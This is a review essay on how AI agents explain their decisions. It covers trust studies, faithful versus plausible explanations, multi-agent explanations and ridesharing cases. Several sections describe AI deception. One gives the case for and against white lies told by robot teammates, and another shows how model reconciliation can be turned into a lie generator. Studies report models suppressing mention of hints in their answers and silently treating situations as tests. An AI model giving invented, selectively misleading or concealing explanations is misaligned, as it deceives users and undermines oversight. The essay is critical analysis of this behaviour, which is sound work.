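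The paper treats both systems as trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate here, though less confidence would be a good result if the system had made a mistake. For the same reason, the study can't show whether contrastive explanations help people notice errors. The analysis also excluded 27 people because their short and long answers about trust didn't agree, which may have affected the results on trust in particular.

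In another experiment, explanations did raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a program that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for the best settings with few trials. They trusted the program significantly more with an explanation than without one, whether it came as a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language. Whether explanations raise trust may depend on how puzzling the system is without them, since most people already understand why a robot would flip a pancake.

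People in the second 2026 study had to act on the explanations quickly. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked with an agent. In this video game, two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning and worked on two levels. The upper level picked one of 12 small jobs, such as fetching an onion or serving soup, and the lower level chose the moves. As its explanation, the agent announced its current job as text or speech, for example when it switched jobs or the human was in its way. Announcements came at least six seconds apart because people in a pilot test found a constant stream overwhelming.

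Teams without explanations scored an average of 125, compared with 114 for teams with them, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.136). Scores rose faster with explanations, by 9.3 points a session compared with 4.6, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.087). If the averages cover all four sessions and the improvement was steady, the teams with explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. That looks more like recovering from a slow start than gaining an advantage, though more sessions might have put them ahead.

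A more reliable finding was that people felt a weaker bond with their teammate when it explained itself aloud. On a seven-point scale, the average bond was 3.2 with speech, 4.3 with text and 4.7 with silence, and the difference was significant even after correction for the number of tests. People didn't find speech more mentally demanding. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that because the agent chose its job afresh at every moment, it would announce one job and then do another, which sounded to listeners like a series of broken promises. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the game.

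The computer voice varied from one browser to another, so a poor voice may explain part of the effect in the speech group, which had only ten people. Nearly all the participants played video games regularly, and they may have worked out how the agent behaved so fast that the announcements only distracted them. With 38 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects on the score, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit or moderate harm.

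### Catching the agent's errors on two kinds of problem

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people can overcome bad advice. Its main measure was *error recovery*, the share of cases in which the AI gave a wrong answer but the person still gave the right one. This is stricter than avoiding inappropriate compliance, because someone who rejects the AI's answer and picks a different wrong one hasn't recovered.

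In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing picture in a pattern. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Some students saw only its answer, while others also saw a written explanation by a language model, a heat map or the probability the AI gave each option. Students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors with the fluent written explanations and 37.5% with the probabilities.

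The gap is large, but the differences across the groups just missed significance (p = 0.055), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the kinds of support. The percentages are consistent with 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80, if each group had 20 people with four chances each to catch an error.

In a second experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school entrance test, and the ranking reversed. Explanations written by a language model gave the highest accuracy (72.5%) and the best recovery (47.5%), ahead of both the probabilities and explanations written by experts.

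Cohen and colleagues offer some possible reasons. A logic question is already in words, so a written explanation can lay out the argument for the reader to check. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to turn the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also more useful on the puzzles, where the AI often spread them over several options, which showed people that it was unsure. On the logic questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't show which reason mattered most.

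In both experiments, the kind of support that people rated highest also led to the best performance. These results favour relying on preferences more than Silva and colleagues' results do. But each person saw only one kind of support, so the experiments compare group averages. They suggest that ratings can sometimes help to pick a good default, but they don't show whether an individual does best with the kind she prefers.

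An earlier experiment by the same team is another reason to be cautious about explanations in general. Twenty-seven students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. Their initial confidence was a better predictor of what they would do. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time if they were most confident. Half of the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 language model that was often wrong about these puzzles, so a newer model might help people more.

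### Preference, performance or a tested default

An agent could choose an explanation based on a person's preferences or past performance, or it could use a default that has worked for people in general.

Following preferences alone is risky when mistakes could have serious consequences. The pension study shows that people can be just as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one, and users of Silva and colleagues' preferences-only agent approved of it but made worse decisions. A persuasive but false reason could do even more harm. But preferences are a sensible way to choose between explanations that work equally well. If the ward manager makes equally good decisions about approving late deliveries with place names or grid squares, she should have whichever she prefers.

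An agent is right to choose explanations by how well a person performs with them, but it needs to see many of the person's decisions and know which were right. Suppose a driver accepts 20% of wrong suggestions when she sees sentences and 40% when she sees trees. After ten junctions with each format, she will have met only about three wrong suggestions in each. On that sample, she would appear to do better with sentences only 54% of the time. The two formats would tie 30% of the time, and trees would look better about 15% of the time, which would lead the agent to choose the worse format.

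An agent may be able to act sooner if it watches for signs that a person is about to trust it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. People's trust at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether they would rely on the advice. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The method needs an estimate of trust, but it doesn't need to learn which format suits each person. It also deliberately gives people who trust the assistant arguments they may not want to hear.

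The evidence currently favors a tested default. In the driving simulator, always using sentences did about as well as adapting the explanations, and it is far simpler. But a default has to be tested on the task it will be used for, since the best support for visual puzzles wasn't the best for logic questions. The test also has to include cases where the agent is wrong and measure decisions as well as ratings. Even then, a default will fail people who can't use it, such as a blind visitor whom the robot shows a map.

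For the hospital robot, this suggests giving visitors the default explanation. Adapting explanations is more promising for a technician who reviews dozens of the robot's routes each week. The hospital could include a few deliberately bad routes in a practice session, see which explanations help her catch them, and then let her choose among those.

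## Can an explanation suit its listener and still be true?

The bad routes in the technician's practice session would test whether she makes good decisions, but not whether the robot gives her its real reasons.

An explanation is *faithful* if it states the factors that actually produced the action, and *plausible* if the listener finds it believable. Suppose a visitor asks why the hospital robot took the long way, and it answers, "I was avoiding the crowd at visiting time." The visitor can see the crowd, so the answer is plausible. But the planner has no information about crowds, so the answer isn't faithful. "The cost of edge 14 rose to 720" might be faithful, but the visitor would have no idea what it meant. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust*, treat plausibility as a key quality of explanations, but they also list the risk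 that an explanation is plausible but untruthful among the main limits of explainability.

A faithful explanation can still be false about the world. For example, the robot might cite beds that a porter has just moved. A supervisor who hears this explanation can correct the robot, but the story about the crowd would hide the mistake.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) test the factors given in a language model's explanations, without looking inside the model. A factor is *necessary* if changing it would change the output, and *sufficient* if the output stays the same when the factor is kept and the other changeable information is removed.

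Both tests apply to the supervisor's example. Beds have slowed the corridor from 5 minutes to 12, and the 7-minute lift is out of order, so the robot takes the long way, which takes 8. The beds are necessary for that choice, because the robot would use the corridor if it were clear. They aren't sufficient, because the robot would take the lift if it were working. The beds and the broken lift together are sufficient. The necessity test can reject a real reason, though. If cleaners had also closed the corridor, the beds would fail the test, because the robot would still take the long way if they were moved.

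### Selecting, simplifying, omitting and inventing

Any explanation that suits its listener leaves something out or rewords it. Suppose the robot's record also shows that the 12-minute estimate comes from only two runs:

| What the robot does | Example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Selects one true reason | "The lift is out of order." | The ward manager calls an engineer, when moving the beds would have been quicker |
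| Simplifies | "The corridor is blocked." | A nurse on foot avoids a corridor she could walk through |
| Omits a qualification | "The corridor takes 12 minutes." | The manager plans a month of deliveries around two bad runs |
| Invents a reason | "I was avoiding the crowd." | Immediately, even if the listener happens to do the right thing |

A workable test for an explanation that selects, simplifies or omits details is whether the listener would decide differently after reading the whole record. An explanation that invents details is unacceptable even if her decision would stay the same.

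Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a personal assistant could influence its user's decisions by presenting information selectively, even if every fact it disclosed was true.

Model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the listener's false beliefs, can unintentionally mislead in this way. Suppose the supervisor thinks the corridor takes 5 minutes, the lift 7 and the long way 6, when the long way really takes 8. The smallest complete explanation corrects only the corridor time. The long way then looks faster than the lift, so she has no more questions. But she accepts the plan partly because she still underestimates the long way, a mistake that the robot had detected and left uncorrected.

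*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that minimal explanations might count as lies by omission, because they may rely on a person's false beliefs. A monotonic explanation, which must remain valid whatever else she learns about the robot's model, would mention the lift too, but she would still expect the delivery two minutes early.

### Reasons that a human might have given

Some systems give up faithfulness by design. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that explains moves in Frogger, an arcade game about a frog crossing a road and a river, as a human player might. Sixty people played the game, which paused for 10 seconds after each move so they could say why they had made it. This produced over 2,000 moves with reasons attached. A neural network of a kind used for translation then learned to turn a description of the game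 and the latest move into a sentence explaining that move.

One version of the network received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog and produced short reasons about the next step. The other received the whole board and produced longer reasons about steps further ahead. For a move to the right, the short reason was that there were cars to the left and in front. The longer reason was that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side.

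In a first study, 128 people rated the program's reasons above randomly chosen human ones but below the best human ones. In a second, 65 people compared the program's detailed reasons with its short ones. The detailed reasons gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the short ones. People also preferred the detailed style for a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

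None of this shows that the reasons were faithful. The network received the state of the game and the move, but no information about how the move was chosen. The moves in these studies came from human players, so there was no agent's reasoning to report. The researchers had found that a learning agent could play well with only the small window. If such an agent had made the moves, the detailed explanations could have cited cars and logs it couldn't see. Participants took the detailed style as a sign of long-term planning, but the style came from a separate network that didn't choose the moves.

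Ehsan and colleagues call the sentences "rationales" and openly accept a less accurate picture of the agent's decisions in return for speed. They suggest adding other methods when people need a deeper explanation. This compromise is reasonable for a game but much riskier after a robot's mistake, when people may use the stated reason to decide what to repair.

### Using the listener's beliefs against her

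Ehsan and colleagues' program has no model of the person reading its output. An agent that models its reader's beliefs could mislead that reader more precisely.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes *obfuscation*, which leaves an observer with several possibilities, from *deception*, which makes a false possibility look the most likely. In one example, two factories store two packages each, and a truck picks up two of the four. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from, but a hostile one can't. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer still has four possible pairs to consider. If it takes both from the same factory, the friendly observer knows exactly what it is carrying, while the hostile observer has six possible pairs to consider. Taking both from the same factory therefore informs the friendly observer and leaves the hostile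 one uncertain, without a false statement to either.

Model reconciliation needs only a small change to produce lies. If a designer removes the rule that every correction must agree with the agent's own model, the same search can use any statement that makes the plan look best. The original supervisor thought the corridor took 5 minutes and the lift 7, and knew that the long way took 8. An honest explanation needs two corrections. The single false statement that the long way takes 4 minutes would also satisfy her, so a program that minimises the number of corrections would choose the lie. Allowing false statements gives the search many more statements to consider, and according to the book, telling the truth may be computationally easier.

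An agent may deceive people for kind reasons. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* describes a hypothetical personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. An agent can also mislead people about itself. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study whose scenarios included a housekeeping robot secretly filming a visitor and a shop robot falsely complaining of pain.

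### White lies in a team

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people online whether such lies are acceptable if they help a team. In one scenario, two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a winding route because rubble blocks the direct path in several places. The other has only the old map and asks why. An honest answer has to mention all the rubble, while falsely claiming that one door is blocked would justify the route in a single sentence.

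Across the scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. About 60% approved of the white lie when it was told to a robot teammate. Support fell if the teammate was likely to find out, unless that teammate was a robot. Participants either imagined misleading a teammate or judged a robot that misled somebody else, so nobody answered as the person deceived. The questions also presented the lie as effective, which a real rescuer couldn't know in advance.

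The case for white lies is that in a rescue, communication may be slow, the full reason may be hard to follow, and delay can be deadly. The agent may also have better sensors and more computing power than its teammate. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors have sometimes withheld bad news or prescribed placebos for the patient's good.

There are several arguments against them:

- *The agent may be wrong.* A faulty sensor or an overlooked fact could make the lie harmful, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests that people may judge a robot that lied more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.
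- *The false belief outlasts the conversation.* A rescuer who later needs a way out may avoid a door that works.
- *Lies use up trust.* Placebos depend on patients trusting their doctors, so they work less well once the practice becomes known. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's term for this, "cumulative harm".
- *Deception undermines consent.* In Chester v Afshar (2004), British judges held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, although the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation.

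The medical precedent is also weaker than it looks. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that support for deceiving patients has declined. Doctors and patients also share an understanding that treatment should restore the patient's independence, but people generally have no such understanding with machines.

In the rescue scenario, the rescuer could truthfully give the short answer that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. With a human teammate, more than half of the participants approved of this answer and only 15% objected. The answer isn't strictly faithful, because the rescuer hadn't reasoned in those terms, but it accurately summarises the effect of the rubble that the rescuer did take into account. White lies are worth considering only where no such summary exists, and the survey doesn't show how often that happens.

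### What language models leave out

A language model can give unfaithful reasons without anyone designing it to. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, but this text may not mention what influenced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 *open-weight* models, whose internal parameters are public, on 498 multiple-choice questions. The study added hints to the questions, such as one that exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user, and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. The lowest-scoring model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of these cases, and the highest-scoring model did so in 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

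In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but about 28.6% of the time in the final answer, which is what a listener usually reads. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. The count alone can't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

The exact rates are uncertain, since three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An agent's rate could also be higher or lower, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from spending an hour booking a trip.

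Newer models may put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain a language model's activations in words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative as training continued.

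The researchers used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the translated activations showed this more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them it hardly ever appeared in the model's visible reasoning.

In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even an accurate translation might not explain an action, because a model can represent a fact that has no effect on what it does. To find out whether the fact has an effect, researchers would also have to change the model's representation of it and see whether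 the action changed.

### Safeguards

The single record of reasons that helps an auditor can also keep explanations faithful, provided it shows how the agent decided. But a language model may misread even a good record. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) explains the decisions of robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching structures of checks and actions. The researchers gave two language models all the information their own method used, but the models couldn't consistently link causes to effects. This failure matters most when cause and effect are far apart in time. It is therefore safer to have a dedicated algorithm find the reasons and use a language model only for the wording.

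Tailoring should then affect only which reasons the listener hears and how the agent words them. Checking an explanation against the record catches invented reasons more easily than misleading omissions. The agent's model of the listener can help with the omissions. If the model predicts that the ward manager would act differently after reading the whole record than after hearing the explanation, the agent should add another fact from the record.

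Keeping the full record lets someone else check that judgement. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that explanations stay linked to their evidence and let users correct the premises. The ward manager could open "Deliveries are running late", see the two blocked runs and report that the beds have gone. Access would need limits, because the record may contain information about other people.

Developers can also test explanations automatically. Pawar and colleagues' method does this for individual decisions by a language model, but not for a whole sequence of actions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) compares language models' explanations of an agent's behaviour with exact results from *model checking*, which calculates what can happen in a mathematical model of the task. This is stricter than asking another language model to judge the explanations,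 but it requires an accurate model of the task, which is feasible for a small grid world and much harder for an agent shopping on the open web. Counterfactual checks examine what would have happened if something had been different. Chaduvula and colleagues add that developers rarely build these checks into complete agent workflows.

Tests should also include listeners, since a fluent explanation can make the agent's errors harder to catch. Mirsky and colleagues want to measure success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, rather than by whether they approve. The technician's practice session could include good routes with false reasons as well as bad routes with true ones. If she rejects the bad routes but misses the false reasons, she can judge routes but can't yet tell when an explanation is wrong.

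These safeguards work best for agents with explicit plans or goals. A language-model agent's log can show what it did, but often not why. If a personal agent tells its user, "I compared three shops, and this one was the cheapest," she can check the pages and prices in the log. If it says, "I chose this shop because you care about quality," the log may contain nothing to support that. In that case, the agent should give her the comparison and leave out the motive.

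## What changes when a decision involves several agents?

An agent that books a taxi for one user can justify its choice by what she asked for, but an agent that puts two strangers in the same taxi has to balance their wishes, and neither of them knows how it does so. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that this makes explanations both more necessary and harder to produce. The passengers also don't know whether the ridesharing program aimed to save time, treat people fairly or make money, whereas someone who asks why a program classified a scan as it did can at least assume that the program aimed for accuracy.

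### A shared taxi

In their main example, the program proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride will take 30 minutes and cost him $25, and the taxi will drop Alice first, which may annoy him. Kraus and colleagues list several facts that the program could give him. Some of them reveal much more about Alice than others:

| What Bob hears | What he learns about Alice |
|---|---|
| Sharing saves him $10 | Nothing |
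| Very few taxis are available | Nothing |
| Her destination is on his route and adds only 5 minutes | Roughly where she is going |
| Dropping him first would add 15 minutes to her trip | How much she would lose |
| She is paying $30 | Her fare |
| She teaches at 8 a.m. and would be late | Her job and part of her timetable |

Bob hears about the route before he decides whether to accept the ride. He would see where Alice gets out if he rode with her, but if he declines, he has learned a stranger's destination unnecessarily.

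The facts also explain different things. The $10 saving is a reason to accept the ride, but it doesn't explain why Alice gets out first. The 15 minutes explain the order if the program compared the two delays, and her fare explains it only if the program favours people who pay more.

Leaving out a name doesn't always protect people. In a second example, Alice and Bob teach in the same classroom for four hours each. Alice can't work after 2 p.m. and prefers not to start before 10, while Bob can teach only between 9 and 4. The program gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4. This is the only timetable that fills all eight hours between 8 and 4 if each teaches in one unbroken block. "A colleague can't start before 9" would explain Alice's early start, but with only two teachers she would know it was Bob. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the explanation Alice gets should depend on their being friends.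 The school could avoid guessing by asking teachers in advance which of their limits it may mention.

### Choosing the explanation that satisfies people most

Kraus and colleagues propose generating explanations in two stages. The program first finds the factors behind the decision, keeps those that matter to the listener, adds relevant preferences of other people and statements about fairness, and combines these into candidate explanations. It then picks the candidate with the highest predicted satisfaction:

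e* = argmax Ŝ(e, listener, decision, setting), over all candidates e.

Here Ŝ is a learned estimate of how satisfied the listener would be *with the decision* after hearing e. To train it, researchers need people's ratings of the same decision with different explanations and with none. Asking people which explanations they like wouldn't provide this data.

The emphasis on satisfaction comes partly from earlier work on ridesharing. *Human Satisfaction as the Ultimate Goal in Ridesharing* (2018) trained a model on people's satisfaction and used it to assign passengers to rides, without explanations. Its assignments beat those that were optimal under a simpler model of satisfaction, so understanding passengers better mattered more than improving the assignment algorithm. In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) applied the idea to choosing explanations, hoping that more satisfied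 passengers would use shared rides more and so reduce congestion and emissions. *Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* suggests giving passengers accurate facts about the alternatives, such as the price of a private taxi.

Satisfaction is a poor target for explanations when the decision is unfair. Suppose dropping Alice off first delays Bob by 15 minutes, while dropping him off first would have delayed her by only 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model predicts that his satisfaction will be 5 if he hears about the $10 and 2 if he hears about the delays, so the program shows him the $10. Bob doesn't complain, and the company has no reason to change the order.

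Kraus and colleagues say explanations should take fairness, envy and privacy into account, and they treat concealment as an ethical problem. But a program that maximises predicted satisfaction will ignore these concerns unless its designers build them in. A safer design would first discard candidate explanations that hide an unfair comparison or reveal too much about someone else, then choose from the rest the one with the highest predicted satisfaction. Its designers could test whether its explanations raise satisfaction with fair decisions more than with unfair ones.

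### Teams that learned to cooperate

Several agents can learn to work together through *multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The result may be a joint policy, which gives the probability of each combination of actions in each combination of states. People can't read such a policy directly, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a policy in three steps:

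1. They describe situations by yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim, then run the trained agents and count how often one situation leads to another.
2. They find the most probable path from start to finish. The path with the largest product of probabilities also has the smallest sum of −log(probability), so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it.
3. They keep only the moments when agents complete a task.

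In one example, a drone and two ground robots work at a disaster site. The full network has 63 states and 577 transitions, but the summary has three entries: the drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone fights a fire.

The method also answers questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" It collects the situations where a rescue can happen and those where it can't, then finds a minimal logical formula that separates them. If it considers every feature of every robot, the answer includes the irrelevant fact that a ground robot has not detected the fire and omits that a rescue takes two robots. A *relevancy filter* keeps only the agents and features that a designer has linked to the task. With the filter, the answer is that the drone rescues the victim when it and a ground robot have both detected the victim.

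Kraus and colleagues had warned that irrelevant information grows with the number of agents. Here, the worst-case work grows roughly as 3 raised to the number of agents times the number of features. For three robots with six features each, that is 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, but filtering out all but the two relevant features reduces it to 3⁶, or 729. In tests, the unfiltered method often failed to finish within an hour for the larger teams, while the filtered one took about four seconds to answer a "when" question about 19 warehouse robots.

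In a study with 116 people, participants answered on average 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. They also scored 1.8 out of 2 with summary charts and 0.9 with animations of the same behaviour. Yet their ratings of charts and animations differed significantly on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The statistical tests seem to treat each answer as independent, although each person gave several, but differences this large would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

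This method assumes that someone can observe the whole team. In a *decentralised* team, each robot follows its own policy and observes only its surroundings. Suppose one hospital robot fetches linen and another fetches medicine before they move a bed together. Neither robot's record shows which errand came first.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, represent the order of tasks with a *Hasse diagram*, which links two tasks only if their order is known. Their explanations use "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those whose order is unclear. For example, task A must be complete before two agents can finish task C, and task B may need to be. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on these diagrams, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate chart for each agent.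 In another group of 21, the "must" and "may" explanations led to more correct answers on all three types of question.

Explanations that include uncertainty can still overwhelm people. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, the method found 153 uncertain conditions for its "when" explanations and no certain ones.

### Other drivers

A self-driving car has to explain itself partly by what other drivers did, and it can only guess where they are going. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduce a method called CEMA that looks for causes by replaying the scene. It

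1. rolls the scene back to a moment before the action;
2. simulates what could have happened next, 100 times in the main tests, with the other cars pursuing various plausible goals;
3. measures what tends to accompany the action across the simulations.

The method gives two kinds of explanation. A *teleological* explanation cites a purpose. To find it, CEMA compares the car's average reward with and without the action:

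Δ = E[r | action] − E[r | no action].

The reward has separate parts, such as travel time and collisions, and the part that changes most indicates the purpose of the action. A *mechanistic* explanation cites what other agents did. To produce one, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the action from the vehicles' behaviour, then reports the features with the most weight. For example, when another car cuts in and slows down, CEMA explains a lane change by the shorter travel time and, if the passenger asks again, by the slower car ahead.

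The causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations in four driving scenarios. CEMA still found the main causes in an expanded version of one scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant.

The researchers then had 54 people watch animations of the scenarios and explain the car's behaviour. Another 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones. CEMA's averaged about 3.3 out of 5, and the human ones averaged 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The human writers had no access to the car's planner, so this comparison shows that CEMA's explanations are as convincing as an observer's but doesn't show whether they are faithful.

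Trust rose by only 0.11 points after people saw explanations, and it remained low. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may prefer more cautious driving. If so, the low trust comes from how the car drives, not from the explanations. For example, when a passenger asks why the car didn't stop to give way, CEMA answers that stopping would have taken longer. The passenger may understand this answer and still find the driving reckless.

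### Why not this robot?

A plan for a robot team can look reasonable to the person approving it even if the data behind it are wrong. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets an operator ask why a particular robot isn't doing a particular task. The program assigns the robot to that task, reworks the schedule and routes, and compares the result with the original plan. It then reports why the alternative is impossible or, if it is possible, which times differ by more than about 10%.

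In one example, the operator asks for the dump truck, instead of the ambulance, to clear some debris. This change raises the total time from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes, and the explanation lists the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second and the dump truck's as 4. An operator who remembers that the ambulance's speed should be 8 metres per second can spot the mistake in the data.

Twenty-two people checked plans for four robots and seven tasks. Four of the six scenarios contained five errors each. People with these explanations fixed 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for people who got a table of time differences from an earlier method. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, averaging 1.33 against 5.24. The gap is probably due in part to the earlier method being unable to respond when an error made the operator's alternative look impossible.

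After making their corrections, people in both groups usually misjudged whether the plan's data were right. Their judgments were correct only 18.2% of the time with the new explanations and 22.7% with the table. Most scenarios still had errors, so many people must have approved a flawed plan. Answers about one robot at a time helped people repair a plan but didn't help them judge whether the whole plan was sound.

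### Partners who are also rivals

Robots in a team usually share a goal. In *mixed-motive* games, players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete, so the effect of a move on other players is part of the reason for it. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, simulate the next turn many times and derive three kinds of explanation:

- *expected payoffs*, or how well each player does on average if the agent makes the move;
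- *probable actions*, or what the others are most likely to do on the same turn;
- *shared interests*, or the correlation between two players' payoffs across simulations in which everyone plays normally.

Expected payoffs and the correlations between players' payoffs have been used to explain moves in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. In one position, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The expected payoffs show that the move is friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy, and the correlations show that Austria's and Italy's interests were already opposed. A positive correlation doesn't prove friendship, though, because two rivals may both gain whenever a third player collapses.

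In a study of 23 Diplomacy players, an explanation that combined all three kinds made players more willing to choose the stronger of two strategies in 65% of cases and never made them less willing. With this explanation, they reported a better understanding of the effects on friends and enemies in 41% of cases, compared with 23% when they saw only the probable actions. In a second study, 33 people advised a player in a game about three robbery suspects. The suspects exchange private messages and then declare each other innocent or guilty. After seeing payoffs and correlations, the advisers moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases.

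These are signs that the explanations persuade people, but not that people play better. The researchers counted a change of mind as an improvement if it went towards the option with the higher expected payoff, and they didn't test what happens when the explanation is wrong.

Language models played the suspects, and the researchers predicted each suspect's probable action by turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words. These predictions sometimes led to an outcome that was improbable with the usual randomness restored. The researchers left this kind of explanation out of the second study.

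### Shared responsibility and conflicting accounts

Suppose two hospital robots meet at a narrow doorway and both wait for a minute. When someone asks why the medicine is late, each robot truthfully answers that it was giving way to the other. The delay happened because both robots follow the same rule for giving way and nothing breaks the tie. Neither robot's explanation shows this, and each manufacturer can say that its robot worked as designed.

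Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues call this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a manifesto on AI agents that carry out the work of organisations. An error could come from the software developer, the organisation that set the rules, the provider of the AI model or the interaction of several agents. A useful explanation for the ward manager would therefore cover both robots together. A simulation like CEMA's could find the cause by replaying the meeting with one robot's rule changed.

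People may also hear conflicting accounts. Calvanese and colleagues expect each agent to answer from its own view of the process, so people who ask different agents must reconcile the answers or accept that they differ. The difference is harmless if Alice hears that her stop is on the way and Bob hears that the order avoids a long delay, since both can be true. But if each hears that the *other* asked for this order, one of them has heard something false. A central program can check for this by drawing all its explanations from one record. A decentralised team has no such record until someone merges the agents' logs, and even then it may be unclear what happened first.

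The logs also contain other people's information. "The other passenger has an early start" reveals little on one morning, but if Bob shares Alice's taxi all week, he will learn her timetable from such explanations. The privacy check should therefore account for what the listener has already heard.

### When the listener is another agent

In the manifesto's main example, a buyer's agent asks suppliers for quotations and picks one. Some of the suppliers are people and some are AI agents. A losing supplier's agent may request an explanation so that it can do better next time.

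Calvanese and colleagues suggest that an agent's preferences about explanations could come from its specification, from a dialogue or from its behaviour. Finding out these preferences may be easier than asking people what they want, because the agent's designer can state them exactly. A supplier's agent might request every criterion and score in a fixed format, which would tire a human reader. An agent's preferences can still change as it learns. The explainer also has to decide whether to send a full explanation each time or only what is new.

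According to the manifesto, explanations should also be *actionable*, meaning the listener can use them to correct a problem without involving anyone else. "Your delivery time was too long" is more actionable than "Your bid scored 61", and "You would have won at $9,800" is more actionable still. But the last explanation could reveal what a competitor charges. The buyer's agent could instead cite a requirement it has already published.

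The manifesto reports no experiments on this, but Orner and colleagues gave language-model agents payoffs and correlations as explanations in the robbery game. The agents followed these explanations in most cases, and the explanations helped counter the models' known tendency to be swayed by the order of the options. But if agents readily follow explanations, a dishonest agent could steer them with false ones. Calvanese and colleagues warn that text from outside can carry hidden instructions, so an agent should treat another agent's explanation as a claim to check.

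### Disagreeing with the decision

Someone who understands a decision may still object to it, and different objections need different responses. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish disputes over facts, which call for inquiry, from competing proposals, which call for deliberation, and conflicting interests, which may call for negotiation. If Bob says that roadworks will make the detour longer than 5 minutes, the program should check the traffic. If he suggests a stop within walking distance of both destinations, it should evaluate that plan. If he says that his time matters as much as Alice's, more facts about traffic won't resolve his objection.

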